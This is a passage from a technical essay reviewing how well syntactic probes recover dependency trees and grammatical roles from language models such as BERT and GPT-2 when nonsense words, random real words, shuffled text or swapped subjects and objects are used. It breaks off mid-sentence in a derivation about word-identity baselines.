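Both probes learn a matrix B that turns the activations of two words into a distance. The structural probe is trained to make this distance match the one in the syntax tree for every pair of words, while the perceptron probe is trained only to recover the correct tree.

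Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, adapted the perceptron probe from a 2005 parser and gave it exactly as many adjustable numbers as the structural probe. For each sentence, training reduces this quantity:

error = (total predicted distance along the links of the annotated tree) − (total predicted distance along the links of the shortest tree)

The shortest tree is the minimum spanning tree under the current B. The error is never negative, and it is zero when the annotated tree is the shortest. Suppose that in "The chef chopped the onion" B puts "chopped" 1.5 from "onion" but only 1.2 from the second "the", and that the other links are right. The shortest tree then links "chopped" to "the", and the error is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Training changes B to bring "chopped" closer to "onion" and move it away from "the". A perceptron probe can therefore succeed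 by sorting pairs of words into near and far, without recording that the two articles are four links apart.

The usual score for the perceptron probe is UUAS, the percentage of correct links. For the structural probe, Hewitt and Manning also introduced distance Spearman, or DSpr. It ranks all pairs of words by their predicted distance, ranks them again by their distance in the tree, and measures the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, even if the predicted distances are wrong. But even a chain that links each word of the chef sentence to the next has a DSpr of 0.72.

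The choice of score can decide which probe looks better. On multilingual BERT, Maudslay and colleagues found that the perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. This is expected, because the perceptron probe was trained for UUAS and the structural probe for DSpr. In the Jabberwocky test, Maudslay and Cotterell report only UUAS for the perceptron probe and only DSpr for the structural probe, so any disagreement between the two sets of results could come from the probe or the score.

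### Baselines that can't read

Besides layer 0 and fastText with positions, Maudslay and Cotterell used two baselines that ignore the words altogether.

The path baseline links each word to the next. In "I povicated your briticists very much", three of its five links are correct, for a UUAS of 60%.

Majority uses only the length of the sentence. For a nine-word sentence, it counts how often each pair of positions, such as first and third, is linked in the nine-word sentences of the training data. It then builds the tree with the highest total count and gives that tree to every nine-word sentence. Above 40 words there are too few examples, so it uses Path instead. Neither baseline's output depends on whether a word is "enjoyed" or "povicated", so each baseline gets the same score on both test sets.

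### How far the scores fell

Maudslay and Cotterell trained the probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on 1,398 sentences, each in its original and its Jabberwocky version. They tried every fourth layer of the large version of each model and kept the layer that worked best on ordinary text. A different layer might have worked better on invented words.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 UUAS points on average, but all three still beat every baseline. On the Jabberwocky sentences, BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fastText with positions, a large gap for text whose nouns and verbs were mostly new to it.

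The results were worse with the structural probe. BERT's lead over Majority shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, a 53% drop, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017, a 77% drop. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below even Path at 0.584.

The percentages make the change seem bigger than it was because the leads were small to begin with. Majority's score stays fixed, so BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. On ordinary text, a structural probe with access to BERT's activations was just 0.078 ahead of a method that uses only sentence length. That small lead is arguably stronger evidence against DSpr as a measure of syntax than any effect of the invented words.

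A test that used newer models and no probe also found a partial loss. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' performance on grammars based on sentence structure with their performance on artificial grammars based on word position. The performance gap was smaller on Jabberwocky sentences but remained in every model.

### A weak model or a weak probe

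Maudslay and Cotterell say that the fall may reflect a weakness of the probes, and they do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Word clues help predict structure in ordinary text, so training encourages a probe to use them. If B relies partly on information in the activations about words like "chef" and "onion", its predictions will get worse when those words are replaced, even if the model still represents the structure correctly. Maudslay and Cotterell conclude only that existing probes rely on meaning to some extent, and that researchers should not cite them as evidence about syntax alone.

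They say a fair test would also train the probe on Jabberwocky sentences, but this would take more invented words than they had. Presumably the same 1,361 forms would have recurred so often in training that the probe could have learned them as vocabulary.

Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, give a more general reason for caution, which is that no number of negative results can show that a model can't learn a given aspect of syntax, even though one sound positive result is enough to show that it can.

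The best evidence that training matters comes from Kasai and Frank. They trained the same parser in three ways and tested each version on newspaper text, first intact and then with the content words blanked out. The scores are UAS, the percentage of words attached to the right head:

| What the parser saw in training | Ordinary text | Content words blanked |
|---|---|---|
| All the words | 93.6 | 84.9 |
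| All the words, but with 75% of content words hidden at random | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Function words and parts of speech only | 90.7 | 90.7 |

The parser with normal training lost 8.7 points. Hiding words during training reduced the loss to 1.1 points and barely affected performance on ordinary text. Both parsers had the same design and were tested on the same sentences, so most of the 8.7-point loss came from an unnecessary reliance on words, which the parser had learned in normal training.

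A probe may not recover as easily as Kasai and Frank's parser, because they could retrain the whole parser and supplied it with correct parts of speech. Training a probe changes only B, so the language model would still compute activations for words it had never seen. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that Llama2-7B represents real and scrambled words differently, and that the difference develops in the early layers and persists through the middle ones.

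Maudslay and Cotterell also expect too much when they say that a probe that had learned syntax should do just as well on Jabberwocky sentences. Some sentences have two possible trees, and we can choose between them only by knowing what the words mean. Kulmizev and Nivre's example is "the dog chased the cat from the room", where "from the room" most likely modifies "chased" but could modify "the cat". In "The prunk smeaved the glorb from the flimp", nothing favours either reading. The test keeps the original sentence's tree as the correct answer, so it counts the other reading as an error.

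Kasai and Frank recognised this problem and trained the parser in the last row as a more realistic standard. It scored 2.9 points below the normal parser on ordinary text, and the parser in the middle row lost even less when the content words were removed. The comparison is rough because the treebank and the measure differ from the probing test's. Still, a loss of one to three points is much smaller than 15.4, which suggests that ambiguity created by the missing words does not explain most of the probes' loss.

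### "Pov", "ic", "ated"

One possible cause is that BERT's tokenizer, the program that prepares text for the model, splits invented words into pieces. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "povicated", so the tokenizer has to use pieces that do have entries, perhaps "pov", "ic" and "ated".

*Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) used random real words in its "Jabberwocky" sentences, such as "She traded her the epicenter", to avoid "potential instability" from tokens the model had never seen. That worry isn't quite right for models with subword tokenizers, because they split an invented word into pieces the model has already seen.

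Tokenizers choose pieces by how often strings of letters occur, without regard for grammar, so a model may not receive a word's ending as a unit. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give examples from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian ending that means "little". But it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a recognisable part of an Italian word. Real words can also be split in the wrong place. The French verb "entrons" has the ending "-ons", but a tokenizer can include it in the longer piece "rons".

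Maudslay and Cotterell's probes add to the problem by using only the first piece of any word the tokenizer splits, rather than an average of the pieces. For "povicated" that would be "pov", which leaves out the "-ed" that marks the word as a verb. BERT and RoBERTa can make up for this because their vector for "pov" can reflect what follows. GPT-2's vector can't, so the probe has to find the word's place in the tree without its ending.

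This matters less on ordinary text, because tokenizers keep most common words whole. So some of GPT-2's poor result may come from the first-piece rule rather than from something GPT-2 failed to learn. Maudslay and Cotterell don't discuss this possibility. Averaging the pieces would be a simple way to check.

The fastText baseline builds a word's vector from all the overlapping strings of letters in it, so its vector for "povicated" does reflect the ending. This advantage makes BERT's lead of 20.4 points over fastText more impressive.

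### What the endings and small words still reveal

Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish syntactic structure from its coding properties, the visible devices that signal that structure in a language. In English, these are mainly word order, function words and inflection. Jabberwocky sentences are designed to keep all of them, because people use the same signals when they read Carroll's poem.

But a probe can also use the signals to take shortcuts. In "I povicated your briticists very much", the ending "-ed" after "I" indicates a verb, and "your" indicates that a noun is coming. A crude rule would link "your" to the noun after it, "very" to the word after it, and everything else to the verb. It gets all five links right. A probe that could detect only parts of speech and positions could do the same. Its success on such sentences would show that it doesn't need word meanings, but not that it has found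 a full syntax tree in the activations.

Some endings reveal more than the part of speech. An "-ist" is normally a person, as in "dentist" or "pianist", so "briticists" sounds like a group of people and hence a likely subject. The ending is a small lexical confound in a word that was supposed to have none. (In this sentence the clue is misleading, because the briticists are the object.)

Language models may not pick up much of this. Chen and colleagues gave 60 Italian speakers a real word and two invented ones, and asked which invented word was closer in meaning to the real one. FastText matched people's choices 66.3% of the time. Of five large language models, only one matched them more often than chance, and only with one of two prompts. The experiment tested meaning, not grammar, so it doesn't show how well the models use "-ed" and "-s".

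### A hundred and twenty-five trees

Maudslay and Cotterell argue that even a nearly perfect score on Jabberwocky sentences wouldn't show that a model has a deep understanding of syntax, because the trees in these tests are so simple, with no labels or direction. A sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻² possible trees of this kind, so a five-word sentence has 5³ = 125.

Linguists usually work with trees that also say which word is the root and what kind of relation each link represents. Any of the five words can be the root, and each of the four links can have one of 36 labels:

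5 × 125 × 36⁴ = 1,049,760,000

A lucky guess is far less likely with over a billion candidates than in the simple version. In the simple version, five words make ten possible pairs, four of which are links, so a random tree would get 40% of the links right on average.

The numbers are less striking for longer sentences. A 20-word sentence has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible simple trees, and a random one would get only 10% of the links right. The stronger part of the argument is that real trees are far from random. Some are much more common than others, which is how Majority can do so well without using the words in the sentence. A probe can learn the same regularities.

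Undirected, unlabelled trees also don't show which noun is the subject and which is the object, the distinction that word clues are most likely to reveal. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have the same tree, so a probe can score 100% on both without identifying the subject of either. Labels would fix this by marking the subject and object. For the other regularities, Maudslay and Cotterell suggest training probes on artificial treebanks designed to have as few statistical shortcuts as possible.

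## Random real words that keep the sentence grammatical: treebanks in five languages

Real words avoid the tokenizer problems of invented ones like "povicated", but a random real word can easily make a sentence ungrammatical. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies), which replaces words in a treebank but keeps its syntax trees. The resulting sentences are nonsensical but mostly grammatical. They applied SPUD to Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and found that probes trained on ordinary text kept most of their accuracy. This result is more favorable to probes than the Jabberwocky study's, but SPUD also leaves more of the original clues in place.

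### An earlier test on phrases

The same four researchers had tried a looser method in 2022 (Arps et al.). That study used constituency trees, which group words into phrases instead of linking them in pairs. In "The chef chopped the onion", "the onion" is a noun phrase, and "chopped the onion" is a verb phrase that contains it. Constituency trees are more detailed than dependency trees. In the Penn Treebank, they contain 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees, while the dependency trees contain only 54% of the word groups in the constituency trees.

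In one task, a linear probe used the activations of two words to predict the smallest phrase containing both, such as the verb phrase for "chopped" and "onion". Three such probes, applied to each pair of neighbouring words, gave enough information to rebuild the whole tree.

Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of all words, function words included. They also trained probes on the altered text, which Maudslay and Cotterell had wanted to do but couldn't for lack of invented words. The scores below are F1 for whole trees:

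| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | RoBERTa | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Ordinary text | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary text | 78.3 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa lost 9.8 points from the first row to the last. The 2022 study suggests this may have happened because the probe still used meaning or because some of the sentences were ungrammatical. One printed example, which contains "ca succeed either board as a cash-rich director October 213,000", is certainly ungrammatical. But the network with random weights lost 6.7 points, so RoBERTa's lead over it only narrowed from 31.2 points to 28.1. Most of RoBERTa's loss therefore doesn't seem to involve anything it had learned about combining words.

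I would put less weight on another of their findings.

Arps and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations) by their importance to a probe that marks where phrases begin and end. Only 20.7% of the neurons in the top tenth for ordinary text were also in the top tenth for the most altered text. They presumed that the probe had shifted from meaning to syntax. But the overlap between the two altered versions was only 26.6%, so the ranking seems to change a lot between any two datasets.

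### Matching a word to its place in the tree

SPUD replaces only content words, including names. A new word must have occurred elsewhere in the treebank with:

- the same part of speech
- the same relation to its head, the word it depends on
- the same relations to its own dependents

In the chef sentence, "chopped" is the verb at the root of the tree and has a subject and an object. "Forgave" can replace it if the treebank somewhere uses "forgive" as a root with a subject and an object. "Stay" normally can't, which rules out the 2018 recipe's "It stays the shuttle". The program searches by dictionary form, so any form of "forgive" counts as a match. It then looks up the form with the right tense and number. In Arps's *Creating Nonsensical Dependency Treebanks for Multiple Languages*, "We have an entire new set" becomes "We kidnap a pregnant international fire".

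The rule is so strict that the program often finds no replacement, especially for verbs, which have the most varied dependents. In the English test set, it replaced only 59% of the verbs, compared with 83% to 86% of the words in each of the other content classes. Counting function words and punctuation, it changed 38% of the text.

Like the 2019 recipe for low-resource parsing, the rule preserves a lexical confound. The paper's appendix acknowledges that a word's tendency to be a subject remains after the replacement.

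### Repairs for each language

A replacement word can fill the same place in the tree and still make the sentence ungrammatical. If "bicycle" replaces "apple" in "an apple", the article must change too, so the program looks up how the next word is pronounced and writes "a bicycle". It does the same for "le" and "l'" in French. Some French adjectives go before the noun ("grande maison", big house) and others after it ("voiture rouge", red car), so a replacement adjective must occur on the same side of its noun elsewhere in the treebank.

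German adjectives change their endings with case, number, gender and other features. The available resources don't record all of these consistently, so the program requires the new adjective to have the same ending as the old one. For Arabic, it only removes diacritics, such as short-vowel marks, which makes more replacements available.

Arps and colleagues left one known problem in the Russian sentences. Some Russian verbs take an accusative object and others a genitive one, so swapping one kind of verb for the other leaves the object in the wrong case. They didn't fix this because probes still did well on Russian, which is a poor reason, since the repairs were meant to show how probes do when the grammar is intact.

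For each language, a native speaker with linguistic training read at least 100 sentence pairs and reported errors. The researchers adjusted the rules over two or three rounds.

### The ratings

Arps and colleagues then compared SPUD with the 2018 recipe of Gulordava and colleagues. Raters saw an original sentence and two random-word versions of it, one from each method, without being told which was which. They judged whether each sentence was grammatical:

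| Language | Sentences | Raters | SPUD grammatical | 2018 recipe grammatical | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 153 | 2 | 72.5% | 9.5% | 0.58 |
| English | 39 | 2 | 78.2% | 35.9% | 0.51 |
| French | 30 | 1 | 86.7% | 0% | – |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Values of 0.5 to 0.6 are moderate. The samples are small, and the French result is based on one person's judgments of 30 sentences, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

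The raters also judged which version was closer in syntax to the original. They chose SPUD 81% of the time in German, 71% in English and 87% in French. Kappa for this question was only 0.17 in German and 0.09 in English. These low values overstate the disagreement, because two raters who nearly always choose the same option will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement.

SPUD is clearly the better method, but its sentences are not reliably grammatical. The paper expresses confidence that errors are rare, yet its raters rejected 27.5% of the German sentences and 19.2% of the English ones. Errors could still be rare per word, since one bad word is enough to make a sentence ungrammatical. The rate per sentence is more worrying for a probe that has to recover the whole tree.

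### How improbable the sentences are

To check that the new sentences really break up the usual company of words, Arps and colleagues measured how probable language models find them. The standard measure for an autoregressive model is perplexity. For a sentence of n words (or word pieces), it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

If a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Higher perplexity means a less probable sentence.

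A masked model uses the context on both sides of a word, so it needs a different formula. Pseudo-perplexity hides each piece in turn, takes the model's probability for it given everything else, and averages in the same way. This makes long words look too easy to predict. If a tokenizer splits "accordeon" into "accord" and "eon", the visible "eon" makes the hidden "accord" very easy to predict. A corrected version also hides the later pieces of the same word. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, later used this version to test whether masked models prefer grammatical sentences.

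Some sentences are far more probable than others regardless of their words, so Arps and colleagues divided each new sentence's score by the score of its original. A ratio above 1 means the new sentence is less probable. For every language and model, at least three quarters of the ratios were above 1. The largest ratios came from short, familiar phrases. When "U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations" became "Can Bay Committee on Williss'", its perplexity under mGPT, a multilingual autoregressive model, rose about a thousandfold.

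At the other extreme, random replacement turned "Can you cover for me today?" into "Can you go for me tomorrow?", a sensible sentence with half the perplexity of the original. In a stranger case, "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". Multilingual BERT's ordinary pseudo-perplexity was lower for this sentence than for the original, with a ratio of 0.76, but the corrected version was higher, with a ratio of 2.27. Presumably the model could use some pieces of "inappropriateliest" to guess the others.

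The ratios were higher for mGPT than for multilingual BERT in all five languages. Arps and colleagues had expected this, because multilingual BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, and these narrow down what can fill it even in a nonsensical sentence. But among models trained only on English, the ratios were higher for RoBERTa, a masked model, than for GPT-2. Arps and colleagues concede that training data and tokenizers may explain such differences better than whether a model uses context from one side or both.

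An improbable sentence is not necessarily hard to probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability hardly affected what their structural probes recovered.

### A probe for labelled trees

For the probing experiment, Arps and colleagues used DepProbe. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced this probe to recover the dependency labels and directions that earlier probes left out. One matrix, B, turns the activations of two words into a distance, as in the structural probe. A second matrix, L, turns the activations of one word into probabilities for 37 relation labels, such as subject, object and root.

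DepProbe builds the tree outward from the root, starting with the word that has the highest root probability under L. In the chef sentence, this should be "chopped". DepProbe then attaches the word closest to "chopped" according to B, say "chef", and keeps attaching whichever remaining word is closest to a word already in the tree until none are left. Every link points away from the root, and each word takes its most probable label from L.

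The choice of root therefore determines the direction of the links. If L wrongly selects "onion" as the root, B can still supply all four links correctly, for a UUAS of 100%. But "chopped" then depends on "onion" instead of the reverse, so two of the five words have the wrong head and the UAS is 60%.

With multilingual BERT, DepProbe has about 127,000 trainable parameters, compared with 183 million for a full parser that also retrains the language model. In the original study, DepProbe averaged 60% LAS over 13 languages and the parser averaged 88%. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that DepProbe labelled function words nearly as well as the parser did. They attributed this to function words being a small, fixed set with similar vectors wherever they occur. SPUD leaves all function words unchanged.

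### What the probes lost

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on ordinary text in each language and tested it on ordinary and random-word sentences. The table gives LAS on ordinary text and the fall, in points, on random words. The figures in brackets are the separate falls for labels and for attachment (UAS):

| Language | Multilingual BERT, LAS | Fall (labels / attachment) | mGPT, LAS | Fall (labels / attachment) |
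|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 (5.5 / 7.3) | 53.4 | 13.5 (7.7 / 12.6) |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 (2.3 / 3.8) | 52.2 | 6.5 (5.2 / 5.5) |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 (2.0 / 4.4) | 64.0 | 6.7 (2.8 / 6.2) |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 (1.7 / 3.4) | 79.9 | 8.1 (3.6 / 6.8) |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 (1.5 / 3.2) | 69.6 | 6.0 (3.0 / 5.4) |

With multilingual BERT on English, the probe kept 94% of its score. Even in the worst case, mGPT on Arabic, it kept 75%. Changing the random words or the probe's starting values had very little effect on the scores.

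Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning, but the percentages alone can't support this. When they ran the same probe on multilingual BERT's embedding layer as a static baseline, its LAS on English fell from 33.7 to 30.5, so it kept 90% of its score. A probe with no access to sentence structure can therefore look almost as robust, because most of the text is unchanged and the new words still suggest their usual roles.

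The lead over this baseline is better evidence. In English it was 34.2 points on ordinary text and 33.3 on random words. In the other four languages it changed by no more than about two and a half points, and in German it grew. So context from multilingual BERT helped the probe about as much on random words as on ordinary text.

### Labels, attachment and the missing right-hand context

Attachment accuracy fell more than labelling accuracy in every row of the table. A word's label can often be guessed from the word alone, since "quickly" is nearly always an adverbial modifier and "the" a determiner. A probe on the embedding layer labelled 65.4% of English words correctly but found the head of only 45.6%. To find a head, a probe has to pick one word out of the whole sentence, and it helps to know that words like "chefs" and "chopping" often occur together. SPUD keeps words in the grammatical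 roles they usually have, but removes this clue when it replaces either word.

Arps and colleagues attribute mGPT's larger losses to its one-sided context. This does limited harm on ordinary text, because "chef" is a likely subject even before the verb appears. With "carpet" in its place, the guess is worse, and mGPT cannot use the later verb to correct it, as multilingual BERT can.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The two models also differ in size, training data and tokenizer. Among the English-only models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa both lost 3.6 points in attachment, and GPT-2 lost more only in labels, 4.5 points against RoBERTa's 2.5. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,577 accuracy scores from the literature and found no significant difference between autoregressive and other models, though most of those scores don't come from nonsensical text.

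An appendix to the SPUD paper splits the results by the direction of the link. It defines "left" links as those in which a word comes before its head, and counts only 37% of English links as left. But English articles, prepositions and subjects all come before their heads, as do three of the four dependent words in the chef sentence, so the appendix has probably swapped the two directions. If so, mGPT's attachment score fell more for words whose heads had already appeared, in every language but English, where the two falls were about equal. One-sided context doesn't predict that pattern. The comparison is also confounded, because many of the words that come before their heads are function words, which SPUD never replaces.

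### Broken grammar in the looser recipes

Another appendix experiment matters more for the studies that came before. Arps and colleagues made a second set of random-word sentences in English and German. They kept the language-specific repairs but matched only the part of speech, ignoring each word's relations to its head and dependents. Here is multilingual BERT's LAS on all three kinds of text:

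| Language | Ordinary text | SPUD | Part of speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 63.8 | 59.2 |
| German | 80.2 | 76.2 | 75.0 |

In English, the looser design more than doubled the fall, from 4.1 points to 8.7. If the extra 4.6 points come from errors such as verbs with the wrong kinds of objects, then over half of the larger fall is unrelated to the missing meaning. The same would apply to earlier work that matched words by part of speech and inflection, including the agreement tests of 2018.

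That is probably an upper limit. The looser recipe can make a noun the subject even if it is hardly ever one, so it also removes clues to a word's role that SPUD keeps. A control for word identity is supposed to remove those clues. The looser recipe probably also replaces more verbs, and so changes more words per sentence. Isolating the effect of grammar would require changing the same words in both versions and comparing only sentences that raters accept.

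In German the extra loss was only 1.2 points. Arps and colleagues suggest that the loss was larger in English because position is a stronger cue to grammatical relations there. It isn't obvious why that would matter, because both recipes leave word order unchanged. The German probe might equally have held up better because its treebank had 13 times as many words to train on, or because German has case endings.

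### Beside the Jabberwocky study

Both groups trained probes on ordinary text and found that they performed worse on nonsense. Maudslay and Cotterell stressed the drop, while Arps and colleagues stressed how much performance remained. The two readings are compatible because a probe can use word clues when they are available and still recover much of the tree without them.

The 15.4-point average fall with invented words is hard to compare with the 4.1 points here, because the two tests share the English Web Treebank but little else. The 15.4 points are UUAS, from a perceptron probe on large English models, while the 4.1 points are LAS, from DepProbe on a smaller multilingual one. Maudslay and Cotterell also used only the first piece of a split word, where Arps and colleagues averaged the pieces. And SPUD's replacement words keep their habitual roles, which invented words don't have. The 2022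 study nonetheless made a comparison of this kind, and attributed its own smaller loss to words that the model already knew.

A fair comparison would run one probe on one model with both kinds of sentence. Many probing studies still use neither. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which traces how syntax trees build up across BERT's layers, acknowledges that word meanings may have affected its results and leaves Jabberwocky sentences to future work.

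## Swapping subject and object: the grammatical role probes of 2022

SPUD's random words tend to keep their usual roles, so a probe can still predict some of the roles from the words. Swapping the subject and object, as in "The onion chopped the chef", makes this clue misleading. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried this on BERT and GPT-2, using probes that label a noun as the subject or object of its clause. The probes' labels depended mostly on the word in the early layers, but on the noun's place in the sentence in the later layers, even where the word suggested the opposite role.

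### A puzzle about shuffled text

The experiments respond to several studies that found language models manage surprisingly well without word order, which English speakers rely on to tell who did what to whom. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For 98.7% of the examples in one dataset, at least one way of shuffling the words still led to the right answer. This could easily happen by chance, because a sentence has many shuffled versions and the task has only three possible answers.

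Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) found stronger evidence in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They trained RoBERTa on text with every word moved to a different place in its sentence, then trained it further on a set of language tasks with the words in normal order. On average it scored only 3.3 points lower than a version trained on ordinary text.

They also tested these models for syntax in two ways. The first column of scores below is the UAS of a linear dependency probe on the Penn Treebank. The second is the percentage of correct verb forms in Wikipedia sentences with at least one attractor, where guessing would score 50%:

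| Text the model learned from | Dependency probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, with pairs of neighbouring words kept together | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 59.0 |

Shuffling the pairs lowered the probe's score by less than two points but lowered the model's score on agreement by 30 points. A trained probe can therefore fail to detect damage that is obvious in the model's own predictions.

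In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled models had not lost word order entirely. The shuffling came before the tokenizer split words into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. From the activations of the model trained on fully shuffled text, a simple classifier could identify which of two words came first 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 50% for a model with no information about position. They also found tasks on which shuffling lowered scores more, by about eight points on average. One is deciding who "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which depends on who did the explaining.

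More recent results partly support the view that order matters in training. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn, but that reversing sentences makes little difference.

### How often the words are enough

Papadimitriou and colleagues explain the puzzle by the redundancy of word order. If the words themselves usually reveal their grammatical roles, a model that ignores word order will make few mistakes on ordinary text.

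Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took clauses from real text and reduced each to its verb and two nouns, with the nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog". Participants had to pick the noun doing the action, and were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, where the researchers had also removed the case endings. The easiest clauses had a person or animal acting on a thing, and the hardest had a thing acting on a person or animal.

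These figures leave out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the English sample. Many pronouns, such as "he" and "him", show their role by their form. When Mahowald and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses with a subject and an object. They also trained classifiers on the static embeddings of the verb and the two nouns in 30 languages. The median accuracy was 87%, about the same as people's.

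In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) tested the redundancy explanation directly. They trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John". No model could do much better on the second kind, because "John beats Sam" contains the same words. They then gave RoBERTa scrambled sentences in seven language tasks. Its answers tended to stay the same when the original order was easy to recover, though the interval for the average effect just included zero. Scrambling hardly affected its judgments of whether a film review was positive.

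Evidence that a model uses word order therefore has to come from the clauses in which the words are not enough.

### A probe for each layer

The 2022 probes follow the design of *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021), which trained probes to tell subjects from objects in multilingual BERT, in 24 languages. In the best layers, accuracy was above 90% for most of the languages, but these earlier probes were detecting animacy as well as syntax. Among nouns with the same grammatical role, they gave animate nouns a clearly higher probability of being the subject.

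In their 2022 study, Papadimitriou and colleagues probed BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, which have 12 layers each. They trained one probe for each layer, one for layer 0 (the word and its position), and one for the static embeddings alone. Each probe is an MLP with 64 hidden units that takes the vector of one noun and returns the probability that the noun is a subject. The training data were 864 subjects and 864 objects from English treebanks.

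### Prototypical and non-prototypical nouns

The static probe also sorts the test nouns. Its only input is the word, so its answer amounts to the role one would guess without the sentence. A noun counts as a typical subject if the probe gives it a subject probability above 0.5, and as a typical object otherwise. A noun is prototypical in a sentence if its actual role matches this guess, and non-prototypical if it doesn't. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald's *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*, a shorter version of the study, contrasts "The man held the umbrella" with "The umbrella protected the man". Both nouns are non-prototypical in the second sentence.

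Sorting nouns this way is convenient because nobody has to label them by hand as people or things, but it also means that the static probe scores 100% on prototypical nouns and 0% on non-prototypical ones by definition. The finding is therefore how the gap between the two groups changes in later layers, since the sorting method itself creates the initial gap.

The sorting also ignores the verb. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "baffled", "map" and "traveler". Taken alone, "map" looks like an object and "traveler" like a subject, but anyone who sees all three words will guess that the map baffled the traveler. "Map" counts as non-prototypical in that clause, even though a reader can guess its role from the words alone.

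### Experiment 1: ordinary sentences

For prototypical nouns, the probes did well from layer 0 to the last layer. For non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers predicted the role the word suggested, which was wrong. The probes improved gradually through the first half of BERT and were accurate only after the middle layers. GPT-2 gave similar results.

An average over all nouns would hide this. If 90 of 100 nouns are prototypical and the probe gets those right in every layer, its overall score rises only from 90% to 99% between a layer where it gets none of the other ten right and a layer where it gets nine right. A researcher who saw only those two scores would probably conclude that BERT encodes grammatical role from the earliest layers.

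Part of the improvement may come from better classification of individual words. The static probe was trained on fewer than 2,000 nouns, so it must sometimes misclassify a word's usual role. If it wrongly classes "plumber" as a typical object, then "plumber" as a subject counts as non-prototypical. A later probe may get that noun right by correctly classing it as a typical subject, without using the sentence.

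The more important question is whether the later layers encode the order of the words or which words occur together. For example, umbrellas protect people much more often than people protect umbrellas. Experiment 1 can't distinguish between these explanations, because the probe would find the right answer in both cases.

### The swapping rules

For Experiment 2, Papadimitriou and colleagues made pairs of sentences with the same words and opposite roles. They searched a treebank for verbs with a subject and a direct object, and exchanged the two nouns if the clause met these conditions:

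- Neither noun is a pronoun, since "him chopped the onion" would be ungrammatical.
- Both are singular or both are plural, so the verb still agrees with its subject.
- Neither belongs to a compound or a full name, which the swap would split.

The swap moves only the two nouns and leaves their articles, adjectives and other modifiers in place, so "A girl raises her hand" becomes "A hand raises her girl".

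The paper lists ten randomly chosen swapped sentences, which are less tidy than the example with the onion and the chef. "Assistant Professor" was evidently not marked as a compound, because one sentence has "Professor interviewed Assistant Wikinews". Another contains "only a high-level information", where the article no longer fits the noun. "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy" makes about as much sense as the original. Only three of the ten originals have a person acting on a thing, as the chef does on the onion. In several of the others, such as one about a video that shows an approach, neither noun is an obvious subject.

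Papadimitriou and colleagues say they chose English partly because they could check the sentences and filter out ungrammatical ones. Some clearly got through.

### Why word identity scores 50%

Despite these oddities, the design keeps its main strength, which is that no rule based on word identity can beat chance on the pairs, whatever the nouns are.

Call the two nouns a and b, with a as the subject of the original sentence. Let p(w) be the probability of "subject" that a rule gives to word w. The rule looks only at the word, so p(a) and p(b) are the same in both sentences. The probabilities it gives to the correct answers are:

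| Sentence | Noun a | Noun b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | p(a) | 1 − p(b) |
| Swapped | 1 − p(a) | p(b) |

The four entries add up to

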